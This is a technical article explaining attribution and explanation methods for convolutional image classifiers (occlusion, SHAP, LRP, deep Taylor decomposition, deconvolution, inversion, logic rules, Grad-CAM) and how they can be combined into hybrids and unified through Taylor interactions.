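# Hybrid explanation methods for convolutional neural networks

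## The seven explanation methods and what each one measures

Hybrid explanation methods combine two or more existing techniques to show why a convolutional neural network assigned an image to one class and not another. This type of model learns to classify images from labelled examples. Its accuracy comes from millions of numerical weights, but nobody can tell why it chose a class by reading those weights directly. Most explanation methods produce an attribution map, or heatmap, which scores each pixel or patch by its contribution to the network's output.

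Researchers have proposed many explanation methods since about 2013, and their weaknesses differ. Occlusion works on any network but produces blurry maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation produces sharp maps in milliseconds but needs access to every weight. Logic rules can represent the absence of a part, which no heatmap can. A hybrid is meant to combine methods that make up for one another's weaknesses.

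Seven component methods cover most of the field: occlusion, SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), deep Taylor decomposition, deconvolution, inversion and logic rules. They do not all measure the same thing, so whether a hybrid can combine their strengths depends first on what each one measures.

### How a convolutional network scores an image

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, often 3 × 3. The network slides each filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The output is a feature map, a new grid with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, for instance a vertical edge. ReLU (rectified linear unit) then sets every negative value to zero. Pooling layers shrink the feature maps, typically by keeping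 only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block.

The network repeats these steps many times. Filters in deeper layers take feature maps as their input, so they respond to combinations of earlier patterns, first corners, then textures, then something like an eye or a wheel. The final layers combine all the values in the last feature maps into one number per class, called the class score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities, but most explanation methods start from the class score before softmax.

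At any point in this chain a single unit, or neuron, does the same small calculation:

$$a_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ are the activations (outputs) of neurons in the layer below, $w_{jk}$ are the weights and $b_k$ is a constant, the bias. The difficulty is scale. VGG-16, a network used in many experiments on explanation, has 16 layers and 138 million weights, and needs 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify a single image of 224 × 224 pixels, according to *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* by Samek, Arras and colleagues.

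A linear network with score $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ would be easy to explain, because pixel $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$ and the contributions add up to the score apart from the bias. This property is called conservation, and it means that the scores on the map sum to the output being explained, or to its difference from the output on some baseline image. Real networks are not linear, and in a nonlinear function such as $f(x, y) = x \cdot y$, the two inputs matter only jointly, so any division of the credit between them is a convention. Occlusion, SHAP, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition each follow a different convention. Deconvolution, inversion and logic rules do not divide the score.

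### Covering parts of the image: occlusion and SHAP

To make an occlusion map, one covers a patch of the image with grey, runs the network again and records how far the class score falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced the procedure for convolutional networks. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write it as

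$$R_i = f(x) - f\big(x \odot (1 - m_i)\big)$$

where $m_i$ is a mask with the value 1 on patch $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. In this version the covered pixels become zero. Zero is then the baseline, the value that stands for "this part of the image is absent". Blur or the average colour of the dataset would serve as well, and would give a somewhat different map.

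Occlusion only requires running the network, so it works on models behind a web service and on models without usable gradients. Its scores also have the most direct meaning of the seven methods, since each one is an observed change in the output. It is slow, however, and its maps lack detail. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels that moves 16 pixels at a time has 169 positions on a 224 × 224 image, so one map takes 170 runs of the network, including one on the original image. Halving the step roughly quadruples the number. In a 2020 benchmark, Samek and colleagues obtained 2.4 occlusion maps per second on VGG-16, compared with 204 for LRP.

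Covering parts of the image has two further faults that matter for hybrids. First, a grey square adds a new object to the picture, so the score may fall because of the square's sharp edges rather than what it hides. Filling the hole with plausible background using a generative model reduces this problem. The second fault is redundancy. Suppose a network detects faces and one visible eye is enough for the full score, so that $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ for the two eyes. Covering either eye alone changes nothing, so both eyes receive an importance score of zero although together they produce the whole output. *Model-specific Explainable Artificial Intelligence techniques* (Khan, 2022), a bachelor's thesis that surveys the field, describes this as the saturation problem of all methods that change the input.

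SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations) deals with the two eyes by covering parts of the image in many combinations. It rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. The players here are pixels or image regions, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the class score when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible. With $P$ as the set of all regions, region $i$ receives

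$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-1-|S|)!}{|P|!}\ \big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The Shapley value of region $i$ is the average rise in the score when that region is uncovered, taken over all orders in which the regions can be uncovered one at a time. In the example of the eyes, whichever eye appears first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each receives ½. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the output on the whole image and the output with everything hidden. They are the only way of dividing the payoff that has this property and also treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to players who never change the payoff, and gives each player the sum of their shares when two games are added together.

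That uniqueness is SHAP's main selling point, but it depends on how "hidden" is defined, which the axioms don't specify. Samek and colleagues give two definitions in current use, setting the hidden features to zero and averaging the network's output over the values that the hidden features might plausibly take given the visible ones. Each definition produces its own set of unique Shapley values. Computing exact values for every pixel is also impractical, since just twenty regions have 2²⁰ subsets, about a million, and a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Practical versions such as Kernel SHAP run the network on a sample of subsets and fit a linear surrogate (a simpler, readable model trained to reproduce the network's outputs) to the results. The resulting values are estimates for regions, rarely for individual pixels. Many of the sampled images also have half their content missing, which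 takes the network much further from its training data than one grey square does.

### Sending the score backwards: LRP and deep Taylor decomposition

LRP needs no covered images. One runs the network once, stores every activation, assigns the class score to the output neuron as its relevance, and then passes that relevance down layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Relevance is the general name for the score that a backward-propagating method gives to a neuron or pixel. The basic rule is

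$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

Each neuron $k$ distributes its relevance to the neurons below in proportion to their contributions to its activation. Take a neuron with inputs 3 and 1 and weights 1 and −1. Its activation is 3 − 1 = 2. If its relevance is 4, the first input receives 3/2 × 4 = 6 and the second receives −1/2 × 4 = −2. These sum to 4, so the total relevance is conserved. Samek and colleagues compare this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it. In practice the biases absorb a little relevance, so conservation is approximate.

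A complete LRP map takes about as much computation as three ordinary runs of the network. It assigns a value to every pixel, but in the 2020 comparison the relevance tended to cover whole features, such as an outline, while gradient methods produced scattered dots. The comparison also used the size of the compressed image file as a rough measure of how much a reader has to take in. On VGG-16, the average was 698 bytes for an occlusion map, 1,828 for an LRP map and 5,795 for integrated gradients, which averages the network's gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one.

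LRP requires a network with a regular sequence of layers, and someone has to write a propagation rule for each type of layer. Under the basic rule, the shares grow very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator approaches zero. Researchers have therefore developed a family of LRP rules.

A map is class-specific if explaining a different output class changes it. LRP maps can be less class-specific than the procedure suggests, because the raw score of one class may rise with evidence for several. Samek and colleagues show this with an image of a passenger car and a locomotive. When they explain the raw score for "passenger car", both vehicles appear as supporting evidence. When they explain the log-odds of "passenger car" for the same network and image, the locomotive appears as evidence against it. The map therefore depends on which quantity is explained,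 and any hybrid that starts from LRP inherits that choice.

Deep Taylor decomposition gives a mathematical reason for rules of this kind. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen reference point by its slope there. If the reference is a root point $\tilde{x}$, a place where the score is zero, then

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i [\nabla f(\tilde{x})]_i\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

and each term of the sum can serve as the relevance of one pixel. Applied to a deep network as a whole, this works badly. The gradient of a deep ReLU network jumps about almost like random noise from one image to a nearly identical one, an effect known as gradient shattering. The resulting maps lack robustness, meaning that they change when the image changes imperceptibly. Nearby root points, too, are often adversarial examples: images that look the same as the original to a person but score completely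 differently.

Deep Taylor decomposition avoids both troubles by expanding one neuron at a time. Suppose neuron $k$ already has relevance $R_k$. One replaces the complicated dependence of $R_k$ on the layer below with a simple model, $\hat{R}_k = a_k c_k$ with $c_k$ constant, picks a root point $\tilde{a}^{(k)}$ at which this model gives zero, and expands around it:

$$R_j = \sum_k \big[\nabla \hat{R}_k(\tilde{a}^{(k)})\big]_j\,\big(a_j - \tilde{a}_j^{(k)}\big)$$

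The small neuron from before shows how much the result depends on the root point. Its activation was 2 and its relevance 4, so $c_k = 2$. With the root point (0, 0), the two inputs receive 6 and −2, exactly as under the basic LRP rule. But (1, 1) is also a root point, since 1 − 1 = 0, and it lies closer to the actual input (3, 1). With this root point, the inputs receive 4 and 0. Both choices conserve relevance, but only (0, 0) gives an input negative relevance, which counts as evidence against the class.

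The standard form of the method behaves like the second choice. According to *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, deep Taylor decomposition uses a root point close to the input, and in ReLU networks it gives the same results as an LRP rule that passes on only positive contributions. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore mostly adds a justification for LRP and a way to derive rules for new layers. Combining the two in a hybrid adds little independent evidence.

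### Reversing the layers: deconvolution, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Deconvolution also runs backwards, but it carries an activation down to the pixels without dividing it into shares. Zeiler and Fergus attach to each layer a second layer that approximately reverses it. During the forward run, every pooling layer records its "switches", the positions of the largest values. One then picks a single activation, sets all the others in that layer to zero, and sends it back through three operations per layer. Unpooling puts each value back at its recorded position, a ReLU removes negative values, and the transposed filters spread the signal over the layer below. The result is a pattern that looks like a piece of the image and shows the strokes or textures that excited the chosen neuron.

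These pictures are sharp, and in 2013 they did a lot to persuade researchers that the inner layers of a network have recognisable content. They are weak explanations of a decision because the values do not sum to a meaningful quantity and the pattern often depends more on the image than on the class. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) objects more broadly that interpreting visualisations of this type is subjective and usually relies on visual inspection by the method's own inventors.

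*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed that deconvolution follows the same backward path as the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, except at the ReLU steps. The gradient passes through a ReLU only where the forward activation was positive, whereas deconvolution passes a signal only where the backward signal is itself positive.

Guided backpropagation applies both conditions at once. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced it because deconvolution depends on switches from max-pooling layers, and its network had no such layers. Deconvolution failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure for the network's higher layers, but applying both conditions made the pictures crisp. Guided backpropagation is therefore a small hybrid of deconvolution and the gradient, and many later hybrids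 use it for fine detail.

For the question of which object matters they mostly turn to Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps $A^k$ are small but rich in meaning. It gives each feature map one weight for class $c$, the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the map's $Z$ positions, and adds up the weighted maps:

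$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In VGG-16 those feature maps measure 14 × 14, so each value covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels in the original image, and the final heatmap is a smooth blob. The blob moves when one chooses a different class to explain. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on this family of methods and traces most later variants to two defects of Grad-CAM. The last layer is spatially coarse, and the averaged gradient can miss evidence confined to a small spot or fade when the network is saturated.

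### Explanations that are not heatmaps: inversion and logic rules

Inversion starts from the features that a layer computed for an image $x_0$ and searches for an image that reproduces them. Writing $\Phi$ for the part of the network up to that layer, the search is

$$x^* = \arg\min_x\ \|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0)\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(x)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ penalises unnatural images, for example those with abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One begins with random noise, computes the mismatch between the two sets of features, follows its gradient back to the pixels, adjusts them slightly and repeats, usually some hundreds of times. Inversion of an early layer returns something close to a photograph. Inversion of a deep layer returns a rough scene in which parts are recognisable but colours and exact positions have drifted.

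The difference between $x_0$ and $x^*$ shows what the layer has discarded. Plain inversion does not take the class into account, so it does not show what the class score depends on. For example, a layer may preserve the texture of the grass even though later layers do not use it. The reconstruction is also not unique, because many images share the same features and the penalty term determines which one is selected. A related technique, activation maximisation, searches for an image that maximises a class score. This image shows the network's typical case for that class, but does not explain the network's output for any particular image.

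Logic rules explain a network with a set of if-then statements instead of an image. The classic way to obtain them is to train a surrogate. Khan describes DeepRED, an algorithm that starts at the output and fits small decision trees that predict each layer from the one below. It then turns the trees into rules and merges the rules of all layers into one set that links the input to the class. These rules can be quite readable for tables of medical data, but for images the inputs are pixels, and a rule about the brightness of a single pixel is not useful to a reader.

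Rules about images therefore need names for the parts. The approach Khan calls concept embedding with inductive logic programming first finds the directions in a layer's activations that correspond to labelled parts such as "nose" or "eye". A rule-learning program then takes the parts found in each image, along with the network's output, and searches for short rules that fit. One of Khan's examples amounts to "an image shows a face if it contains a part and that part is a nose". Unlike a heatmap, such rules can express the state of a part (a highlighted eye may be open or closed), its absence, and the relation between two parts.

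A rule set matches the network on most images but not all, so its faithfulness, or how well it reflects what the network actually uses, has to be measured separately. Khan finds that DeepRED trades accuracy for simplicity. Someone also has to label the parts, so the explanation can only use terms that person thought of.

### The seven side by side

Methods that produce logic rules differ in whether they need access to the network's internals. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists DeepRED and the concept-based approach as tied to the internals, and LIME-Aleph as a rule learner that works on any model. The number of passes for occlusion in the table assumes 32-pixel patches that move in steps of 16 pixels.

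| Method | Needs the weights? | Network passes per explanation | Resolution | Class-specific? | Conserves? | Form of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | No | 170 forward | Patch | Yes | No | Heatmap |
| SHAP | No, in the Kernel SHAP version | 2ⁿ forward for n regions; a sample in practice | Region | Yes | Yes, to the difference from the baseline output | Heatmap with positive and negative scores |
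| LRP | Yes | 1 forward, 1 backward | Pixel | Partly; depends on the rule and on the quantity explained | Yes, apart from biases | Heatmap with positive and negative scores |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | Yes | 1 forward, 1 backward | Pixel | Partly, as with LRP | Yes, with suitable root points | Heatmap with positive scores only |
| Deconvolution | Yes | 1 forward, 1 backward | Pixel | Hardly | No | Image-like pattern |
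| Inversion | Yes | Hundreds, forward and backward | Pixel | No | No | Reconstructed image |
| Logic rules | Usually | 1 forward per image in the training set, then rule learning | Named part | Yes, one set of rules per class | No | Text |

No method in the table is best in every column, which is the argument for hybrids. But combining methods can also remove their advantages. Conservation is a property of a complete set of scores, and most ways of combining two maps do not preserve it. A method that does not need access to the weights loses that advantage when it is combined with one that does.

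### Four places where methods can join

The first place to combine methods is inside the backward pass. LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, deconvolution and guided backpropagation all run the network forward once, then apply a local rule at each layer on the way back, so one can change the rule at only some layers. The established examples are guided backpropagation and composite LRP, which *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* describes as using one rule in the fully connected layers and another in the convolutional layers. If every rule conserves relevance, the whole backward pass does too.

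Methods can also be combined when one supplies a quantity that another uses. Grad-CAM needs a weight for each feature map, but the weight doesn't have to be a gradient. Eshghi and colleagues describe several replacements. Relevance-CAM (2021) takes the weights from LRP, because gradients become unreliable in the middle of a deep network. On ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, it did better than Grad-CAM in shallow layers on two measures of how the network's confidence changes when only the highlighted region remains visible. LIFT-CAM (2021) treats each feature map as a player in a Shapley game and estimates its value with DeepLIFT, a backward method that compares every activation with its value on a reference image. On samples from ImageNet, a standard photo collection, its maps did better than Grad-CAM's in tests that delete or insert the highest-scoring pixels first. Ablation-CAM removes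 one feature map at a time and records how much the score falls, which applies occlusion to the inner layers instead of the image.

These methods compute better weights, but LIFT-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't improve resolution as long as they weight the same small grid of final-layer features. Relevance-CAM produces finer maps only because its weights remain usable in earlier layers. Inversion can also be part of a hybrid method. The systematic review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists guided feature inversion, a method by Du and colleagues that combines reconstruction with a mask over the image.

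Combining finished maps is the easiest option to program because it requires only the maps themselves. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel. *Enhancing Explainable AI* (2024) uses the outline of the Grad-CAM region to remove noise from an LRP map. The researchers also applied the outline to maps from occlusion, sampled Shapley values, DeepLIFT and other methods, and reported that only the pairing with LRP gave comprehensible results. They judged this by eye, from how clearly the outline of a fly stood out. A clear outline does not show that a map is faithful to the network, and a mask that hides everything outside the expected object also hides the background shortcuts that an explanation should expose.

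The last possibility is to translate heatmaps into rules. A heatmap marks regions, a person or a second model names them, and a rule learner builds rules from the names. Here the methods don't conflict, because the heatmap locates the regions and the rules describe what is in them. But errors accumulate from step to step, so if the heatmap misses a part, no rule can include it.

### What surveys have proposed

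Several surveys recommend hybrids, mostly in a sentence or two near the end. Khan writes that "the use of hybrid techniques should be exploited" because they draw on the strengths of both components. Khan's example is the neural-backed decision tree, which replaces a network's last layer with a tree of intermediate categories. But elsewhere in the same thesis, Khan notes that combining concepts with logic brings in the disadvantages of both.

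*A Comparative Study of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) goes further and states that hybrid approaches "provide the most robust explainability". The study applied SHAP, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME (a method that fits a simple surrogate model around one image) to a ResNet50 network and images of seven species. Because it compared single methods, it can show that each one misses something, which is a reason to try combinations, but it leaves hybrids of perturbation-based and gradient-based techniques to future work.

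Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) give the fullest treatment of hybrids in *xAI-CV*, with a separate chapter and a call for "standardized hybrid frameworks" that would make hybrids easier to build and evaluate. They say that hybrids give a more complete view of a decision and allow one method to be checked against another, but they list complexity, the lack of common measures and the effort asked of users as drawbacks. Their examples pair heatmaps with human-defined concepts or with prototypes, which are typical image patches that a network has learned to compare new images with. None of their worked examples combines two of the seven methods. They also do not spell out that agreement between two maps is informative only if the methods can go wrong independently. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation share most of their backward pass, so they would agree even where both are misleading.

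Ibrahim and Shafiq (2023), in *Explainable Convolutional Neural Networks*, list unified evaluation criteria and explanations with semantic descriptions among the open challenges. Heatmaps alone cannot provide semantic descriptions. Eshghi and colleagues use "hybrid" mainly for methods that combine activation maps with extra training signals, such as a requirement that the map shift when the image shifts. They conclude that no gradient-based method, including those that borrow from LRP and SHAP, yet weights the feature maps in a way that guarantees causal faithfulness, high resolution, low computational demand and independence from the model all at once.

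## Where the methods agree mathematically and where they do not

Occlusion, SHAP, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition each give every input a score, but averaging or multiplying their maps makes sense only if the scores are shares of the same thing. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) proved that they largely are. They rewrote each of the fourteen methods, including these four, as a way of dividing the same list of effects among the inputs. Earlier frameworks of this kind covered four to six methods.

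### Separate effects and joint effects

The list contains two kinds of effect. An independent effect is what an input adds to the output whatever the other inputs are. An interaction effect is what a group of inputs adds only when all of them are present. Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a toy classifier for study rooms, whose inputs have the value 1 if an object is in the picture and 0 if it is not:

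$$f = 3\,\text{book} + 2\,\text{desk}\cdot\text{lamp}\cdot\text{book}$$

With all three objects present, f = 5. The book contributes 3 on its own. The other 2 comes from the interaction of desk, lamp and book, and disappears if any one is missing.

To find such effects in a network, one expands its output in a Taylor series around the baseline $b$. A first-order expansion stops after the slopes. The full series continues with higher powers and with products of several inputs, for example a term proportional to $(x_{\text{eye}}-b_{\text{eye}})^2(x_{\text{nose}}-b_{\text{nose}})(x_{\text{mouth}}-b_{\text{mouth}})$. This term becomes zero as soon as the eye, the nose or the mouth takes its baseline value, so it belongs to the three of them jointly. One can sort the whole series in this way. All terms that contain only input $i$ add up to its independent effect $\psi(i)$, and all terms that contain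 exactly the inputs in a set $S$ add up to the interaction effect $J(S)$. With $N$ as the set of all inputs, the output is then

$$f(x) = f(b) + \sum_{i \in N} \psi(i) + \sum_{S \subseteq N,\ |S|>1} J(S)$$

The interaction effects also have a definition without derivatives. Deng and colleagues prove that $J(S)$ equals the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that one computes by hiding inputs:

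$$J(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(x_T)$$

Here $x_T$ is the image with every input outside $T$ set to its baseline value. For two inputs, the interaction is the output with both visible, minus the output with only the first, minus the output with only the second, plus the output with neither. In the earlier example of a face detector that needs just one visible eye, each eye has an independent effect of 1 and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so redundant inputs have a negative interaction.

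Nobody computes the full list for a photograph, because there are too many subsets, the same problem that makes exact Shapley values impractical. The list is useful because it shows how a method handles effects even when nobody has listed them.

### Four ways to divide the same effects

In this framework the score of input $i$ is a weighted sum:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \in N} w_{i,j}\,\psi(j) + \sum_{S \subseteq N,\ |S|>1} w_{i,S}\,J(S)$$

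The weight $w_{i,j}$ is the fraction of input $j$'s independent effect that goes to input $i$, and $w_{i,S}$ is the fraction of the interaction in $S$ that goes to input $i$. The methods differ mainly in these weights.

Occluding a single input gives it a score equal to its independent effect plus the full value of every interaction it takes part in, because hiding the input removes all of them at once. In the study room, the book receives 3 + 2 = 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2. These scores sum to 9 although the output is 5, because the interaction of 2 is counted three times. With the two eyes, the scores are too low. Each eye scores zero because the interaction of −1 cancels its own effect of 1.

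When occlusion covers a patch, every pixel in the patch receives the same score. A pixel's score therefore includes the independent effects of the other pixels in the patch and every interaction that involves the patch, even those that do not involve the pixel itself. Treating non-overlapping patches as single inputs removes this problem, but an interaction between patches is still counted once for each patch involved.

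Shapley values divide each interaction equally among its members, so $w_{i,S} = 1/|S|$. This is because the Shapley value averages over all the orders in which the members can be added. An interaction appears when its last member is added, and each member comes last equally often. The book receives 3 + 2/3 ≈ 3.67, and the desk and the lamp receive 0.67 each, for a total of 5.

Whether LRP agrees with other methods depends on its propagation rule. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator of the basic rule to keep it away from zero. On a ReLU network, its scores equal the gradient multiplied by the input, $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Deng and colleagues therefore class it as a method that uses only the first-order term of each input and omits all higher-order terms, including interactions.

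The gradient here is the slope at the image, not at the baseline. LRP cannot be applied to the study-room formula, which is a product and not a ReLU network. Gradient × input can, and it gives 5, 2 and 2, the same scores as occlusion. The slopes at the baseline would give 3, 0 and 0. So the gradient at the image responds to interactions, but the first-order term leaves out the correction that would reduce the total from 9 to 5.

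Deep Taylor decomposition in its standard form passes relevance only to the inputs that raise a neuron's output. Each of these receives its own effect and a share of its interactions, but also a share of the effects that involve only inputs that lower the output. For example, a neuron with inputs 3 and 1, weights 1 and −1, and a bias of 2 has an output of 4, compared with 2 when both inputs are zero, so the method divides a difference of 2. On its own, the first input raises the output by 3 and the second lowers it by 1. Deep Taylor decomposition assigns 2 to the first input and 0 to the second, so the first input's share includes the second's −1. LRP-αβ multiplies the shares of inputs that raise and lower the output by constants α and β. It mixes the effects in the same way, and is identical to deep Taylor decomposition when α = 1 and β = 0.

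The size of the bias matters because a ReLU neuron without a positive bias outputs zero when it receives only inputs that lower its pre-activation. Those inputs therefore have no separate effect that could be misattributed.

### Three principles of fair division

Deng and colleagues use the formula to state three conditions for a faithful method:

- *Low approximation error*: the scores should cover nearly all terms of the Taylor series.
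- *No allocation to unrelated inputs*: an independent effect should go only to its own input, and an interaction effect only to its members.
- *Complete allocation*: the shares of each effect should add up to exactly that effect.

Complete allocation is stricter than conservation, which concerns only the total. The table gives the paper's verdict on all fourteen methods.

| Method | Low approximation error | No allocation to unrelated inputs | Complete allocation |
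|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion of single pixels, with a fixed or a sampled fill value | Yes | Yes | No |
| Occlusion of patches | Yes | No | No |
| Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LRP-ε | No | Yes | Yes |
| LRP-αβ, deep Taylor decomposition | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gradient × input, Grad-CAM | No | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated gradients, with one baseline or averaged over many | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLIFT (two versions), Deep SHAP | Yes | Yes | Yes |

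Of the seven component methods, only SHAP satisfies all three principles, and strictly speaking only when its Shapley values are exact. LRP-ε and gradient × input satisfy complete allocation only in the sense that they fully allocate the few terms they use. In the study room example, the gradient × input total still differs from the output by 4.

Methods that satisfy all three principles can produce different maps. For an interaction of the form $x_1^2 x_2 x_3^2$, integrated gradients assigns the three inputs 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5 of its effect, in proportion to their exponents, while the Shapley value assigns each 1/3. Deng and colleagues suggest that equal shares may suit images better, because integrated gradients tends to favour pixels with large values, such as white ones. They also say that a method can satisfy the principles without being ideal.

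The experiments give modest support for the three principles. On small networks trained on handwritten digits, methods that satisfied all three were usually better at predicting how altering the image would change the output. On VGG-16 and VGG-19, they were slightly better on average at placing their highest scores inside a box that people had drawn around the object. This second test measures agreement with people's idea of where the evidence should be, but the network may have used other evidence.

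The principles do not cover the choice of baseline, although an earlier version of the theory, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), made an unbiased baseline one of its three conditions. With a black baseline, a white pixel differs from its "absent" value by about 255 and a black pixel by about 0, so a dark object receives little credit even when it decides the classification.

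Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use a small example to show how integrated gradients depends on the baseline. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature an attribution of ½, while the baseline (1, 0) gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Both results are correct for the baseline used.

The meaning of "interaction" depends on the reference point. The 2021 paper expanded the network around the image itself and concluded that single-pixel occlusion leaves interactions out, while the 2023 paper expanded it around the baseline and concluded that occlusion counts them several times. The occlusion scores are the same either way. For example, the book adds 5 by itself if the desk and the lamp are already in the room. Relative to an empty room, it adds 3 by itself and 2 jointly with the desk and the lamp.

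### From smooth functions to ReLU networks

A Taylor series requires derivatives of every order, but ReLU has no derivative at zero. Deng and colleagues propose, in a footnote in both papers, to approximate ReLU networks with networks that use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

A ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space, so every second derivative there is zero. Its interactions come only from crossing the boundaries between regions, so the higher-order terms of the smoothed network depend on how those boundaries are smoothed. The Taylor series may also fail to converge. For standard softplus expanded around zero, it converges only for inputs between −π and π, and activations in a trained network can lie far outside that range.

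The results for integrated gradients, LRP-αβ and deep Taylor decomposition need this assumption because their weights depend on the exponents of the Taylor terms. For occlusion and Shapley values, the assumption is unnecessary. Their weights depend only on which inputs take part in an interaction, and the Harsanyi dividend defines those interactions for any function by hiding inputs.

A second restriction, which matters more for hybrids, is that the theorems on LRP-αβ, deep Taylor decomposition, DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP (which applies Shapley values layer by layer) cover only the step from one layer to the next. They treat a single neuron as the output and the layer below as the inputs. A method that divides fairly at every step need not divide the whole network's output fairly among the pixels. For example, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule matches integrated gradients exactly at each step, but for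 complete networks Sarpong and Commey describe the match as a limiting case for small input changes that applies only to networks built from linear layers and monotone activations. Skip connections, which ResNet-50 uses throughout, break the match.

The numerical check in the 2023 paper does not fill these gaps. It tested the formulas for seven of the fourteen methods, and none of those seven propagates relevance backwards. On a three-layer network with smooth sigmoid activations, the predicted scores differed from the real ones by at most 2.7% (1.2% for Shapley values and 2.5% for single-pixel occlusion). The calculation used only first- and second-order terms, and its baseline was the input plus random noise. A short expansion fits almost any smooth function close to the input, so the result is weak evidence that the formulas are accurate for a deep convolutional network with a black baseline.

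### When two methods give the same map

Attribution methods often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Under certain conditions, however, different methods return exactly the same scores, so combining them adds nothing. Samek and colleagues collect four such results.

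The methods agree most simply on linear models without a bias. Occlusion of single inputs with the value zero, Shapley values with hidden inputs set to zero, a Taylor expansion around zero, integrated gradients from a zero baseline, and LRP-0 (the basic LRP rule) all give input $i$ the score $w_i x_i$. In the study-room framework, they agree because a linear model has no interactions that the methods could divide differently. Occlusion and Shapley values still agree on any model that is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, even nonlinear ones, but gradient × input does not. For $f = x^2$ at $x = 3$, it gives 18, twice the output. Rules that favour positive contributions differ even on linear models. For $f = x_1 - x_2$ at (3, 1), LRP-0 gives 3 and −1, while deep Taylor decomposition in its standard form gives 2 and 0.

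Two further results apply to deep ReLU networks without biases. One states that LRP-0 at every layer equals a first-order Taylor expansion of the whole network at a point just next to zero, on the line from zero to the image. To see this, write the relevance of each neuron as its activation times a factor, $R_j = a_j c_j$. The basic rule then becomes

$$c_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\,\mathrm{step}\Big(\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}\Big)\,c_k$$

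where step is 1 for positive values and 0 otherwise. This is the same calculation that carries a gradient backwards through a ReLU network, so the relevance of a pixel is $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Without biases, the network's output grows in proportion to the brightness of the image, and the gradient stays the same all along the line from zero. The other result follows from this: integrated gradients with a zero baseline averages a gradient that never changes along its path, and so gives the same Taylor expansion.

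LRP-0 and integrated gradients give the same attributions on bias-free ReLU networks, although Deng and colleagues find that the closely related LRP-ε fails their test of approximation error and integrated gradients passes. The two findings concern different functions. A bias-free ReLU network is linear along the line from zero to the image, so its first-order terms add up to the whole output, which is generally not true of a smoothed network or one with biases.

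When the two methods are equivalent, the map they share contains the noise of the raw gradient, which is why Samek and colleagues used a smoothed version of integrated gradients in their experiments. On a bias-free network, averaging the plain versions would take many more gradient computations than a single backward pass and return the same map.

The last result connects LRP with deep Taylor decomposition. LRP-γ strengthens positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ before it distributes the relevance:

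$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)}\,R_k$$

Here $w_{jk}^+$ is the weight $w_{jk}$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a bias-free ReLU network, each such step equals one step of deep Taylor decomposition if one models the relevance as $a_k c_k$ with $c_k$ constant and chooses the nearest root point on a line through the activations. The value of γ sets the direction of that line.

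The neuron from the previous section has inputs 3 and 1, weights 1 and −1, no bias, and a relevance of 4 to pass on.

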